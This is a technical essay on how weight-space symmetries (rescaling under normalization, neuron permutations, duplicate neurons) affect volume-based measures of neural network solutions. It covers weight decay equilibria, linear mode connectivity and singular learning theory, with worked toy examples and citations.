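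Drawing directions at random could not estimate such shares, because in practice no draw would land in the cone. One could instead start at the trained weights and follow great circles, the straightest paths on a sphere, until the loss passes the threshold. Putting each path's stopping angle into the formula for p and averaging over the paths gives a spherical version of the star-shaped volume. The result is always finite, because a great circle reaches the opposite side of the sphere after 180 degrees. However, the longest paths still dominate the average, and the method misses any part of the region that a path can't reach without first crossing the threshold.

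The share also depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose a batch-normalized neuron with two inputs fits its data whenever its first weight is less than a tenth of its second in absolute value. This holds for 6.3% of directions. Recording the second input in units a tenth the size makes its values ten times larger, so a weight a tenth as large gives the same function. The neuron then fits whenever its first weight is smaller than its second in absolute value, which holds for 50% of directions. A learned gain has the same effect. Making one neuron's gain and shift ten times larger changes the shape of the cone in the next layer's weights, although the network can still compute the same functions. The share is therefore comparable between two networks only if their gains are fixed or have a stated distribution.

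### One sphere per filter or layer

When each filter has its own scale factor, it also has its own sphere of directions. The share is then the probability of landing in the low-loss region when every filter's direction is drawn uniformly and independently. A single sphere for all the weights together gives the same number, because the filters' directions are still uniform and independent when a point is drawn uniformly from it. The filters' norms vary in such a draw, but they have no effect on the function.

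Curvature depends on whether we normalize the whole weight vector or each filter separately. *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (Lyu, Li and Arora, 2022) defines spherical sharpness as the largest curvature of the loss after dividing the whole weight vector by its norm. This corrects for multiplying all the weights by one number, but not for changing the filters' relative sizes. If two filters have equal norms and we shrink one tenfold, then rescale the whole vector to norm 1, the function stays the same but the curvature along the smaller filter's weights becomes about 50 times larger. Normalizing each filter separately removes this effect.

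Some weights are not scale-invariant, including the gains, the shifts and usually the last layer. In the normalized two-weight network, half of the directions for w1 (the positive ones) are good, but the share of good values for w2 depends on the range or distribution chosen for it. In the experiments in *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by setting all gains to 1 and all shifts to 0 and freezing the last layer at random values with norm 10. This makes the whole network scale-invariant but limits the functions it can represent.

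With layer normalization, the relative sizes of the neurons' weight vectors within a layer affect the function. Restricting each neuron's weight vector to its own sphere would therefore exclude some functions, so the natural choice is one sphere for all the weights in the layer.

Exact scale invariance describes transformers less well. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) assumes it for its theory but calls the assumption a "strong idealisation". Biases, residual connections and the unnormalized last layer all break the invariance. In many current transformers, each block adds its output to a running total, and the next block normalizes its own copy of that total. Doubling one block's output weights changes the function by giving that block more influence over the total. The function stays the same only if the token embeddings and the outputs of all the blocks grow by the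 same factor, which leaves one free scale for the whole network, whereas batch normalization gives one per neuron.

### Weight decay selects no point on the ray

Weight decay is a common addition to training that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. It corresponds to adding a penalty of (λ/2)·‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights and λ sets the strength. On the hyperbola of the original two-weight network, the penalty is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so it picks out a point on each branch. With scale-invariant weights, the penalized loss along a ray is

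L(w) + (λ/2)·c²·‖w‖².

The penalized loss always falls as c gets smaller, but it has no minimum on the ray because the lowest value would be at the origin, where the normalized output is undefined. Van Laarhoven concluded that weight decay does not regularize such weights in the usual sense of favouring simpler functions.

Training nevertheless tends to settle at a particular weight norm, where gradient steps lengthen the weight vector as much as weight decay shortens it. Moving along a ray doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, every gradient step then makes the weight vector longer, as *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization* (2021) describes.

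Let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and let G be the typical size of the gradient when the weights have norm 1. At norm r, the gradient has size G/r. A step adds about η²G²/r² to the squared norm, and weight decay removes about 2ηλr². These balance when

r = (ηG²/(2λ))^(1/4).

The norm also determines how fast the direction changes. At norm r, the gradient is r times smaller than on the unit sphere, and a step of a given length turns the vector through an angle r times smaller. The effective learning rate is therefore η/r², which at the balance point is √(2ηλ)/G. (van Laarhoven's table lists it as proportional to √(η/λ). But dividing η by the squared norm gives √(ηλ), which also agrees with the paper's result that the best learning rate is inversely proportional to λ.)

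With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and G = 1, the norm settles at about 3.2. Raising η to 0.4 moves it to about 4.5. For a filter with 1,000 weights, that change multiplies raw volumes by 2^500, or about 10^150, even if the filter's direction stays the same. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, derive the same dependence for entropy, a logarithmic measure of how widely SGD's weights spread out once training has settled. For d weights at radius r, the entropy is its value on the unit sphere plus (d − 1)·ln r. Neither raw volume nor entropy can be compared between networks trained with different settings unless the effect of the radius is removed.

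van Laarhoven tested the theory on a four-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Where training had time to settle, the norms were close to the prediction, and settings with the same effective learning rate gave roughly the same test error. When he reset the weights to norm 1 after every step, the strength of weight decay made almost no difference unless it was very large. Without weight decay, the effective learning rate of a larger network's first layer fell tenfold in 50 passes through the data, as *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports.

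Li and colleagues found that the network's behaviour at equilibrium depends on the product ηλ and not on the starting weights. They trained a small digit classifier 500 times under each of three schedules for η and λ. The average training and test errors became equal across the schedules once the products were equal. The number of steps to reach equilibrium was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). In a larger network, the weights kept moving away from their earlier positions long after the error rates had settled. The norm of a well-trained network therefore mostly reflects its training settings and carries little information about the function the network has learned.

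The balance can fail if weight decay is too strong. Gradient descent is usually stable only while the curvature is below 2/η. If scale-invariant weights have curvature κ at norm 1, they have curvature κ/r² at norm r, so the norm must stay above √(ηκ/2). Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, derive this limit for networks in which only some of the weights are scale-invariant, and they link sudden spikes in the training loss to crossing a closely related limit. They found more spikes under stronger weight decay in a 187-million-parameter transformer and in an image classifier. In smaller digit classifiers, the spikes appeared in networks with batch or layer normalization but not in the same networks without it.

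### Training and measuring at a fixed radius

Fixing the norm during training removes this source of variation. Kodryan and colleagues rescaled the whole weight vector to its original norm after each ordinary SGD step, which also keeps the overall effective learning rate constant. They found three regimes. The training loss fell towards zero at low rates and levelled off well above zero at medium rates, while at high rates the network did no better than guessing. The toy loss a²/(a² + b²) shows why the first regime ends above a certain learning rate. Its curvature at norm 1 is 2, so gradient descent converges only if the effective learning rate is below 1. At a rate of 2, the loss settles at 0.25.

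Within the first regime, higher rates led to flatter minima with lower test error. The networks all had the same norm, so differences in overall scale cannot explain this. The minima also lay in different basins, with a barrier of high loss on the straight line between them. Lowering the rate late in training kept the network in its basin, while raising it enough made the network jump to a flatter one.

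Lyu and colleagues observed a similar link between flatness and generalization in a single long run. They trained an 11-layer network on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, using the whole training set for each step. The network classified every training image correctly after about 680 steps. Over roughly the next 47,000 steps, its spherical sharpness fell and test accuracy rose from 69.1% to 72.0%. Training then became unstable, but test accuracy reached 84.3%. The effect disappeared without batch normalization or without weight decay.

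In their explanation, a network that already fits its data has small gradients, so weight decay shrinks the weight norm. This raises the effective learning rate until the weights start to oscillate across the valley of minima, which pushes them along the valley towards lower spherical sharpness. Weight decay can therefore reduce sharpness on the sphere while increasing the ordinary curvature, which is the spherical sharpness divided by the squared norm.

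In *Deep Networks on Toroids*, Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022) also removed the other symmetries by standardizing the weights. They again found that flatter minima generalized better, across several network designs and datasets. These experiments support measuring flatness after removing scale, but they measured curvature, gradients or changes in error, not the share of directions.

In 2026, several groups fixed the norm of the weights in language models to make training more efficient. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the size of each update and the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, this method matched weight decay with 20–30% less training data, as measured by token-equivalent speedup. *Curvature-Conditioned Multiscale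 Momentum with Sphere Constraints for LLM Pretraining* (2026) also replaces weight decay with Frobenius-norm spheres.

Other methods fix the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) sets it in proportion to the square root of the ratio of outputs to inputs. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes a version of Wen and colleagues' method that instead keeps each hidden matrix at its initial Frobenius norm and does not fix the norm of the embeddings.

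The choice of norm affects the measurement because a cone's share of a ball depends on the ball's shape. The two wedges in the toy example fill 6.4% of a disc but 5.0% of a square with sides parallel to the axes. The radius also matters when scale invariance is only approximate, as it is in these transformers. Changing the radius changes which functions the sphere contains, so the share of low-loss directions can differ between radii.

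## How many copies of a solution do permutations make, and does the number matter?

Restricting the weights to a sphere fixes their scale but not the order of the neurons. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer rearranges the weights without changing their values, so all the reordered versions of a network lie on the same sphere. The number of these versions is enormous, but it cancels in some comparisons.

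A hidden layer with n neurons has n! = n·(n−1)·…·1 orderings. If no two neurons have the same weights, each ordering is a different point in weight space. The order of one layer doesn't restrict the order of another, so a network whose hidden layers have n1, n2, …, nk neurons has

M = n1!·n2!·…·nk!

copies of each solution. Tanh neurons add sign flips. Each neuron can flip independently of the others, so a tanh layer with n neurons multiplies the count by a further 2^n. Zhao and colleagues credit this symmetry to Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993). They also cite proofs that, under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function can differ only by reorderings and sign flips. The formula then counts every weight vector that computes the function.

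The two-weight network has one hidden neuron, so there is nothing to reorder. Its tanh version has 1!·2 = 2 copies of each solution, and a second tanh neuron raises the number to 2!·2² = 8. After that the factorials take over:

| neurons, n | orderings, n! | ln n! | ln n! per weight in an n-by-n layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 × 10^6 | 15.1 | 0.15 |
| 512 | about 10^1,166 | 2,686 | 0.010 |
| 4,096 | about 10^13,019 | 29,979 | 0.0018 |

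Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the number of permutation symmetries at 10^35,160 for VGG16 and 10^55,109 for ResNet50, two convolutional networks that classify images. Attention heads add little by comparison. The heads in a 32-head layer can be ordered in 32! ways, or about 10^35.

### When the number cancels

A reordering or sign flip only swaps coordinates of weight space or changes their signs. Unlike a rescaling, it doesn't stretch the space, so all M copies of a basin have the same volume V. They also cover equal shares of a sphere and have equal probability under an isotropic Gaussian. If the copies don't overlap, their total volume is M·V.

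Two solutions A and B of the same network design normally have the same M, so

(M·VA) / (M·VB) = VA / VB.

Comparing one basin of each gives the same ratio as comparing all their copies. (Solutions with duplicate or inactive neurons are an exception, because they can have fewer distinct copies.)

The logarithm of the number of copies is also small relative to the number of weights. Two neighbouring hidden layers of 512 neurons have 262,144 weights between them, so ln 512! comes to about 0.01 per weight. Making 512! copies of a box with one edge per weight increases the total volume as much as making every edge about 1% longer. As the table shows, the effect per weight shrinks as layers get wider.

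### When the number changes the answer

The factor does not cancel when one measurement covers a single basin and the other covers all of weight space. The guess-and-check search in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* can land in any copy of a solution, so its success rate counts all of them. For a ReLU network with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons, an estimate from one basin is smaller by at least 1,166 orders of magnitude because it counts only one copy. A message describing the solution can be about 3,875 bits shorter, or log2(512!), if the receiver accepts any copy.

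It also fails to cancel between networks of different widths. Their ordinary volumes are not comparable in the first place, because they have different dimensions, like an area and a length. Bayesian model evidence is comparable. It is the probability that a network design assigns to the training data D, averaged over a prior distribution of the weights:

p(D) = ∫ p(D|θ)·p(θ) dθ.

This integral is hard to compute, so a common shortcut, the Laplace approximation, replaces the integrand with a Gaussian-shaped peak around one trained weight vector θ*. With N weights, this gives

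p(D) ≈ p(D|θ*)·p(θ*)·(2π)^(N/2) / √(det A),

where A is the matrix of second derivatives of −ln[p(D|θ)·p(θ)] at θ*. But the integral runs over all of weight space, and the formula covers only one peak. If the prior treats all the neurons in a layer alike and is symmetric around zero, each of the M copies has an identical peak. The estimate therefore needs another factor of M. For one hidden layer of n tanh neurons, the correction adds ln n! + n·ln 2 to the log evidence.

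Suppose we use the evidence to choose between 10 and 20 tanh neurons. The smaller network has 10!·2^10, or about 3.7 × 10^9, copies of each solution, and the larger one has 20!·2^20, or about 2.6 × 10^24. Leaving out the correction for these copies favours the smaller network by a factor of about 7 × 10^14.

The correction assumes that the peaks are separate. If the larger network fits the data with only 10 of its neurons, the peaks can overlap, and multiplying by M counts the shared parts more than once. The Laplace approximation is then unreliable even without the correction, because the integrand is no longer a set of isolated Gaussian peaks.

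### Are the copies separate basins?

A network with two ReLU neurons shows how copies can be separate. Let

f(x) = v1·ReLU(w1·x) + v2·ReLU(w2·x),

and train it to output 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1. The weights w = (1, −1) and v = (1, 1) fit both examples, with the first neuron handling positive inputs and the second negative ones. Swapping the neurons gives w = (−1, 1) and the same v. Halfway between these two copies, both incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 on both examples.

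Any path that swaps the neurons, even a curved one, has to take w1 from positive to negative and w2 from negative to positive. When one of these weights first reaches zero, its neuron outputs zero, and the other neuron can respond to at most one of the two examples. The squared error on at least one example is then 1, so the mean loss is at least 0.5. At any loss threshold below 0.5, the two copies lie in disconnected parts of the low-loss region.

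One spare neuron removes the barrier. The third neuron starts with an outgoing weight of zero, so its incoming weight can be set to 1 to match the first neuron's. The first neuron's outgoing weight can then shift gradually to the third, with their sum kept at 1. The first neuron is now spare, so its incoming weight can move to −1, and the second neuron's outgoing weight can shift to it in the same way. The second neuron's incoming weight can then move to 1, and the third neuron's outgoing weight can shift to it. The first two neurons have now changed places, and the function stayed the same throughout.

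Zhao and colleagues report that Şimşek and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this for tanh networks. In a network with the minimum number of neurons needed, the copies are isolated, but adding one neuron per layer joins them all into a single connected set. The connected region around any minimum then contains all M copies, so multiplying its volume by M would be a mistake.

Permutations can also move a solution between regions that are otherwise separate. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* considers linear networks with square, invertible weight matrices. Their zero-loss points form disconnected pieces, but if each hidden layer has at least two neurons, reordering the neurons can always move a point from one piece to any other. The two-weight network has only one hidden neuron, so reordering cannot move a solution from one branch of the hyperbola to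 the other.

The starting weights seem to determine which copy training reaches. Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2023), in *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry*, trained a digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons from its original starting weights and from reordered versions of them. The number of pairwise swaps separating the networks was almost the same before and after training. Since random initialization makes every order of the neurons equally likely, all copies are equally likely.

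### Do different solutions share one basin?

Permuted copies of a network all compute the same function, whereas two networks trained from different random weights usually compute slightly different functions. These two networks may still lie in the same basin once their neurons are put in a common order. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that this is true of most networks trained with SGD if they are wide enough.

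Their test uses the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises on the straight line between two networks:

B(θA, θB) = max over t of L((1−t)·θA + t·θB) − [(1−t)·L(θA) + t·L(θB)],

with t between 0 and 1. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero. According to the conjecture, most SGD solutions belong to a set whose members we can reorder so that no barrier remains between any two of them. Entezari and colleagues leave rescaling out because SGD tends to settle at one particular balance between layers, whereas it is equally likely to produce any order.

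They proved the conjecture for wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer at random initialization. For trained networks, checking every ordering is impossible, so they tested it indirectly by comparing the barriers between independently trained networks with the barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single network. Across more than 3,000 networks, the two were similar.

That result fits the conjecture but doesn't establish it. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that the same result would occur if there were several kinds of solution, with barriers both between copies of the same kind and between different kinds. A direct test requires finding the reordering that removes the barrier.

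*Git Re-Basin* does this with three methods. One pairs neurons that produce similar outputs on the training data, and another trains the reordering itself to lower the loss at the midpoint. The third, weight matching, looks only at the weights. It reorders network B to bring it as close as possible to network A:

1. Start with network B in its original order and pick a hidden layer.
2. Score each pairing of a neuron in A with a neuron in B by the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights.
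3. Choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder that layer of B accordingly.
4. Repeat with the other layers until nothing changes.

In the example with two ReLU neurons, leaving the swapped copy as it is gives a total score of 0, and swapping its neurons back gives 4, so the method finds the right order. With several hidden layers, finding the best overall reordering is NP-hard. Working through one layer at a time takes only seconds to minutes, but it may miss the best reordering.

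All three methods removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Weight matching also removed it between very wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. The barrier remained at standard width, and on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, it fell by 67%. The methods also failed early in training, with some learning rates, on VGG networks trained on MNIST, and on ConvNeXt, a convolutional design with unusually few permutation symmetries.

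A failed search cannot refute the conjecture, because some untried reordering might work. Ainsworth and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for realistically wide networks. A successful search in a wide network also shows little about permutations if the barrier was already low. Before reordering, Entezari and colleagues measured a barrier of only 0.02 on MNIST between networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, compared with 0.90 for VGG16.

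Later work has both extended and limited these results. *BUMP* (2026) notes that the successful residual networks were 16 to 32 times wider than standard and used layer normalization. *REPAIR* (2022) extended the result to batch normalization and to networks without normalization. However, *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) found a notable barrier between convolutional networks even after accounting for permutations, and at high learning rates SGD seemed to find genuinely different solutions. Theory also suggests that increasing width does not always lower the barrier. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained to imitate another such network. As width increased, the barrier left after reordering followed a double-descent curve.

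Connecting pairs of solutions is not enough to place all solutions in one basin, and *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the existing evidence concerns only pairs. Network B may need its neurons in one order to connect with A and in another to connect with C. A single basin requires each network to have one order that works with all the others. The paper offers only early evidence for this stronger claim, finding that barriers among three networks fall as the networks get wider.

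### Transformers need more than reordering

In transformers, reordering alone leaves a substantial barrier. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, added a continuous symmetry, rotation of the running total to which each block adds its output. Many transformers divide this vector by the root mean square of its entries, which rotation doesn't change. Once the learned gains are merged into the next weight matrices, one can therefore rotate the vector and keep the network's output the same by adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Layer normalization allows the same rotations after a small conversion.

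Reordering the d coordinates of the running total is a special case of a rotation or reflection, so many of the d! orderings belong to one continuous family and should not count as separate basins. Only reordering the neurons within feed-forward layers or the attention heads produces discrete copies in the earlier sense.

Theus and colleagues removed the barrier between small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 when they included rotations. When they allowed only reorderings of the running total, a barrier of 0.45 remained. For small GPT-2-type language models, the barrier was 0.41 with rotations and 1.58 with only reorderings.

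Li and Shen (2026) worked with much larger models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They also used the invertible matrices that cancel within attention heads, and they transformed both models instead of fitting one to the other. In the table, "learned alignment" means training the symmetry transformations to lower the loss between the two models. These transformations don't change the function that either original model computes.

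| models and source | no alignment | weight matching | learned alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 (Theus and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| small GPT-2 (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| large vision transformer, ImageNet (Li and Shen) | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia language model, 1 billion weights (Li and Shen) | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

Weight matching did not help the two large models, even with rotations included. Nearly all the improvement came from learning the continuous transformations. When Li and Shen let training change the reorderings as well, none of the pairings changed. For a medium-sized vision transformer, removing the transformations within attention heads raised the barrier from 0.82 to 1.48.

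These barriers are low but not zero. For a language model, a barrier of 0.23 means the worst point on the line has a perplexity about 26% higher than the average of its endpoints. The barrier also varies between model families. It stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a model of similar size. These results support a broader version of the conjecture for some transformers, but the original version, which allows only permutations, does not describe transformers well.

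### What one basin would imply for total volume

Suppose the strong form of the conjecture is true, and we use a measure that makes volumes finite. The part of weight space that SGD reaches would then consist of M copies of one basin, each with volume V, for a total of M·V. Any group of functions would take up the same share of one copy as of the total, so measuring one basin thoroughly would be enough.

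But that basin's volume could not explain why one SGD solution generalizes better than another, because both would lie in it. Only the volume near each minimum could differ. Some evidence suggests that even the aligned basin has a complicated shape. Xiao and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to weight vectors sampled from a Bayesian posterior. Networks drawn from the Gaussian classified 11% of test digits correctly when it was fitted to unaligned samples and 82% when it was fitted to aligned ones, while the original samples reached 98%. A zero loss barrier between two networks doesn't determine the basin's size, because the low-loss line between them can run through a region that is narrow in other directions.

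The conjecture also covers only solutions that SGD finds. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed low-loss solutions without SGD, and no reordering can connect these without a barrier. The volume hypothesis compares the networks that generalize with everything else that fits the training data, so it has to include such solutions. Suppose the solutions that generalize badly occupy K basins that no reordering maps onto one another. Their total volume is then M times the sum of the K basins' volumes. Dividing by the volume of the good solutions cancels M but leaves that sum, and experiments that match one SGD solution with another cannot estimate K.

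## Does symmetry give simpler functions more volume?

If two solutions have the same number of copies, that number cancels when we compare their volumes. But some functions have fewer copies than others, and their copies can also have a different shape. The number and shape depend on how many of the network's neurons the function needs.

Consider a network with two hidden neurons, one input, one output and a smooth activation function σ:

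f(x) = a1·σ(w1·x) + a2·σ(w2·x).

Swapping two different neurons in a layer gives a second weight vector for the same function, but swapping two identical neurons leaves the weight vector unchanged. A layer of n neurons, of which k are identical and the rest are all different, therefore has n!/k! distinct orderings.

But when two neurons are duplicates, their outgoing weights can vary without changing the function. If w1 = w2 = w, the output is (a1 + a2)·σ(w·x), which depends on the outgoing weights only through their sum. If the sum is 1, the weights can be 0.5 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, or 3 and −2. With w fixed, all the pairs that sum to 1 form a straight line in weight space.

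A neuron can also be redundant without being a duplicate. If a2 = 0, then w2 can take any value, which gives another line. The function σ(x) therefore occupies three lines in the four-dimensional weight space. On one line the two neurons share the outgoing weight, and on each of the other two, one neuron has an outgoing weight of zero. The shared line intersects both of the others, which do not meet each other.

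Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, call a weight vector reducible if two neurons have the same incoming weights or a neuron has zero outgoing weights. A smaller network can then compute the same function. They also derive a formula for the number of separate flat pieces (points, lines, planes and so on) that a function occupies. For three hidden neurons with one input and one output, it gives:

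| neurons the function needs | flat pieces | dimension of each | connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 (points) | no |
| 2 | 12 | 1 (lines) | yes |
| 1 | 10 | 2 (planes) | yes |

The number of pieces rises and then falls, but their dimension rises with every neuron that the function can do without.

These moves are not strictly weight symmetries, because sharing an outgoing weight preserves the function only at weight vectors that contain duplicates. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a groupoid, which is like a group except that each transformation applies only to some weight vectors.

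ReLU networks have further equivalences. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) lists them for networks with one hidden layer. Several follow from the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. For example, if three neurons have equal outgoing weights and their incoming weight vectors sum to zero, reversing the signs of all three incoming vectors leaves the function unchanged. In general, reordering and rescaling neurons cannot produce this change. Most networks contain no such triple, so only some functions have these extra copies.

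### The two-weight network in a box

The network f(x) = w2·w1·x has one hidden neuron, and the zero function needs none. We restrict both weights to between −1 and 1 to keep areas in weight space finite. We can then compare the area where the product w1·w2 is within s of 0 with the area where it is within s of 0.5.

For the zero function, any w2 works if w1 is between −s and s, which gives an area of 4s. For larger w1, the size of w2 must stay below s/|w1|, which adds 4s·ln(1/s). The total is

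4s·(1 + ln(1/s)).

For a product of 0.5, w1 must be at least about 0.5 in size, because w2 cannot exceed 1. Integrating the height 2s/w1 from 0.5 to 1 and counting both branches of the hyperbola gives about 4s·ln 2.

| s | area near product 0 | area near product 0.5 | ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 0.28 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.224 | 0.0277 | 8.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00408 | 0.000277 | 14.7 |

The simpler function takes up more of the box, and its advantage grows as the tolerance shrinks. The product is exactly zero on the two axes, which cross at the origin. Near the origin, both weights are small and their product is even smaller, so the low-loss region is wider there.

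### The volume law and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how such volumes shrink. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ C·ε^λ·(ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the positive integer m is the multiplicity. The law applies to the population loss, which averages over the data distribution instead of the training set. It also assumes a bounded weight space, as *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) states. Without a bound, V(ε) for a ReLU network would be infinite at every ε.

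In the two-weight network, the squared error is ε = s². The area near 0.5 is 4·ln 2·ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. The area near 0 is approximately 2·ε^(1/2)·ln(1/ε), so λ is again 1/2 but m = 2. The two functions differ only in the multiplicity m, so the advantage of 0 grows slowly as ε shrinks.

A difference in λ has a much larger effect. If the loss curves upwards in all N directions around a minimum, then λ = N/2. Flat directions reduce λ. Lau and colleagues compare the loss w1² + w2², which has λ = 1, with w1²·w2⁴, which has λ = 1/4. When m = 1, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region after halving ε.

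The learning coefficient λ depends on the function when the two-weight network is extended to d > 1 inputs, so that f(x) = v·(w·x) and w contains d weights. The network computes the zero function whenever v = 0. This fixes only one number, so the volume shrinks in proportion to s, and λ = 1/2. A nonzero function fixes d numbers, so its volume shrinks in proportion to s^d, and λ = d/2. With ten inputs and s = 0.01, the zero function's volume is about 10^18 times that of a nonzero function, ignoring constant factors.

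Similar counting applies to a wider network with 784 inputs, one output, no biases and a smooth activation function without rescaling symmetry. A neuron that the function needs can add up to 392.5 to λ, half its number of weights. A spare neuron adds at most 0.5, because setting its one outgoing weight to zero removes its effect on the output. At ε = 0.01, that difference of 392 corresponds to a factor of 10^784 in volume, while adding a neuron to a layer of 511 multiplies the number of orderings by only 512. So the shape of the set can matter far more than the number of copies, although the law holds only in the limit of small ε and the constants may matter at practical thresholds.

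The constant C accounts for both the number of copies and the effect of rescaling, which multiplies volume by a fixed factor. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of the weights near the minimum. Unlike volume, λ is therefore the same at every point of a rescaling orbit.

Their local version of λ counts only a small neighbourhood of one minimum, and it can vary between points with the same loss. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that the learning coefficient of a larger area is its smallest local value. At small ε, the most degenerate part of the area therefore accounts for most of its volume.

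To estimate the local λ, Lau and colleagues sample weights near a trained network, with a penalty that keeps the samples close to it. Apart from this penalty, the probability of sampling given weights is proportional to exp(−t·loss), where t = n/ln n for n training examples. If volume grows as ε^λ, the average loss of the samples exceeds the minimum by λ/t, so multiplying the measured excess by t gives λ. The estimate depends on the strength of the penalty, and the sampler can take many passes through the data. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the local volume directly, which takes fewer samples and works away from a minimum too.

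### One spare neuron joins the copies

Şimşek and colleagues' result that one spare neuron per hidden layer connects all the reordered copies of a solution holds under three conditions:

- the activation function has a continuous derivative and no rescaling symmetry, which excludes ReLU;
- the smallest network that reaches zero loss has only one zero-loss solution, apart from reorderings;
- the larger network has at least one more neuron in every hidden layer.

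A path of straight segments then connects the copies, with zero loss all along it, as in the earlier three-neuron example. (Tanh networks also have sign-flipped copies, but the spare neuron can take on reversed weights and connect those too.)

A simpler function can have fewer basins than a more complex one and still have more total volume. In a network with four hidden neurons, a function that needs all four has 4! = 24 separate solutions, so at a low enough threshold it has 24 basins. A function that needs only three occupies 60 lines (for one input and one output), but these all lie in one basin.

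The connected set need not contain every zero-loss solution. For one hidden layer, Şimşek and colleagues prove that it contains them all if the data cover the whole input space and the activation function meets conditions that the ordinary sigmoid fails. With a finite training set, other functions may fit the same examples, and their weights may lie outside the connected set.

### What splitting does to curvature

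Sareen and colleagues study the duplicates through neuron splitting. A two-way split replaces one neuron with two that have the same incoming weights and divides the outgoing weights between them in shares α and 1 − α. The split preserves the function but changes the curvature around the solution.

If two copies of a neuron have shares α and 1−α of its outgoing weight, changing the first copy's incoming weight affects the output α times as much as before the neuron was copied, and changing the second's affects it 1−α times as much. Together, the two incoming weights multiply the relevant curvature by α² + (1−α)². Changing either outgoing weight affects the output as much as before, so the two outgoing weights together multiply their curvature by 2.

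For an m-way split with shares α1, …, αm, Sareen and colleagues prove that the product of the nonzero curvatures (the nonzero eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives) changes by a factor of

m·(α1² + … + αm²).

An even split gives a factor of 1, and a split of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 2·(0.81 + 0.01) = 1.64. The volume of the low-loss region across the flat directions is inversely proportional to the square root of this product, so the uneven split divides that volume by about 1.28. The region is thickest when the split between the duplicates is even.

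The theorem assumes zero loss, an original network with no flat directions, and a neuron with as many incoming weights as outgoing ones. When these numbers differ, the paper's appendix shows that an even m-way split multiplies the product by m^(d − c), where d is the number of divided weights and c is the number of copied weights. In the digit classifier whose hidden neurons each have 785 incoming parameters and 10 outgoing weights, an even two-way split of one neuron copies the 785 incoming parameters and divides the 10 outgoing weights. This multiplies the product by 2^−775 and makes the cross-section about 10^117 times larger.

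ReLU also allows the opposite split, which halves the incoming parameters and copies the outgoing weights. This makes the cross-section about 10^117 times smaller. A rescaling turns either split network into the other, so the result of comparing the original network with a split one still depends on the point chosen on the rescaling orbit.

Sareen and colleagues first tested the formula by training small networks to imitate a smaller one. When the original had two neurons and the imitator had three, the measured product and sum of the curvatures matched the predictions to within 0.03%. The activation function met Şimşek and colleagues' conditions, so every solution had to be one of the predicted kinds. In a ten-neuron imitator, eight neurons formed two groups of duplicates, one for each neuron of the original, and the outgoing weights of the other two cancelled.

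They then trained wider imitators with ReLU and sigmoid activations, as well as convolutional networks and small transformers. As width increased, the largest curvature fell, the curvatures became more even, and training generally converged faster. Curvature improved similarly when they trained networks directly on house prices and on CIFAR-10 images. These experiments support their account of curvature but do not measure each function's volume.

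### The chance of starting near a solution

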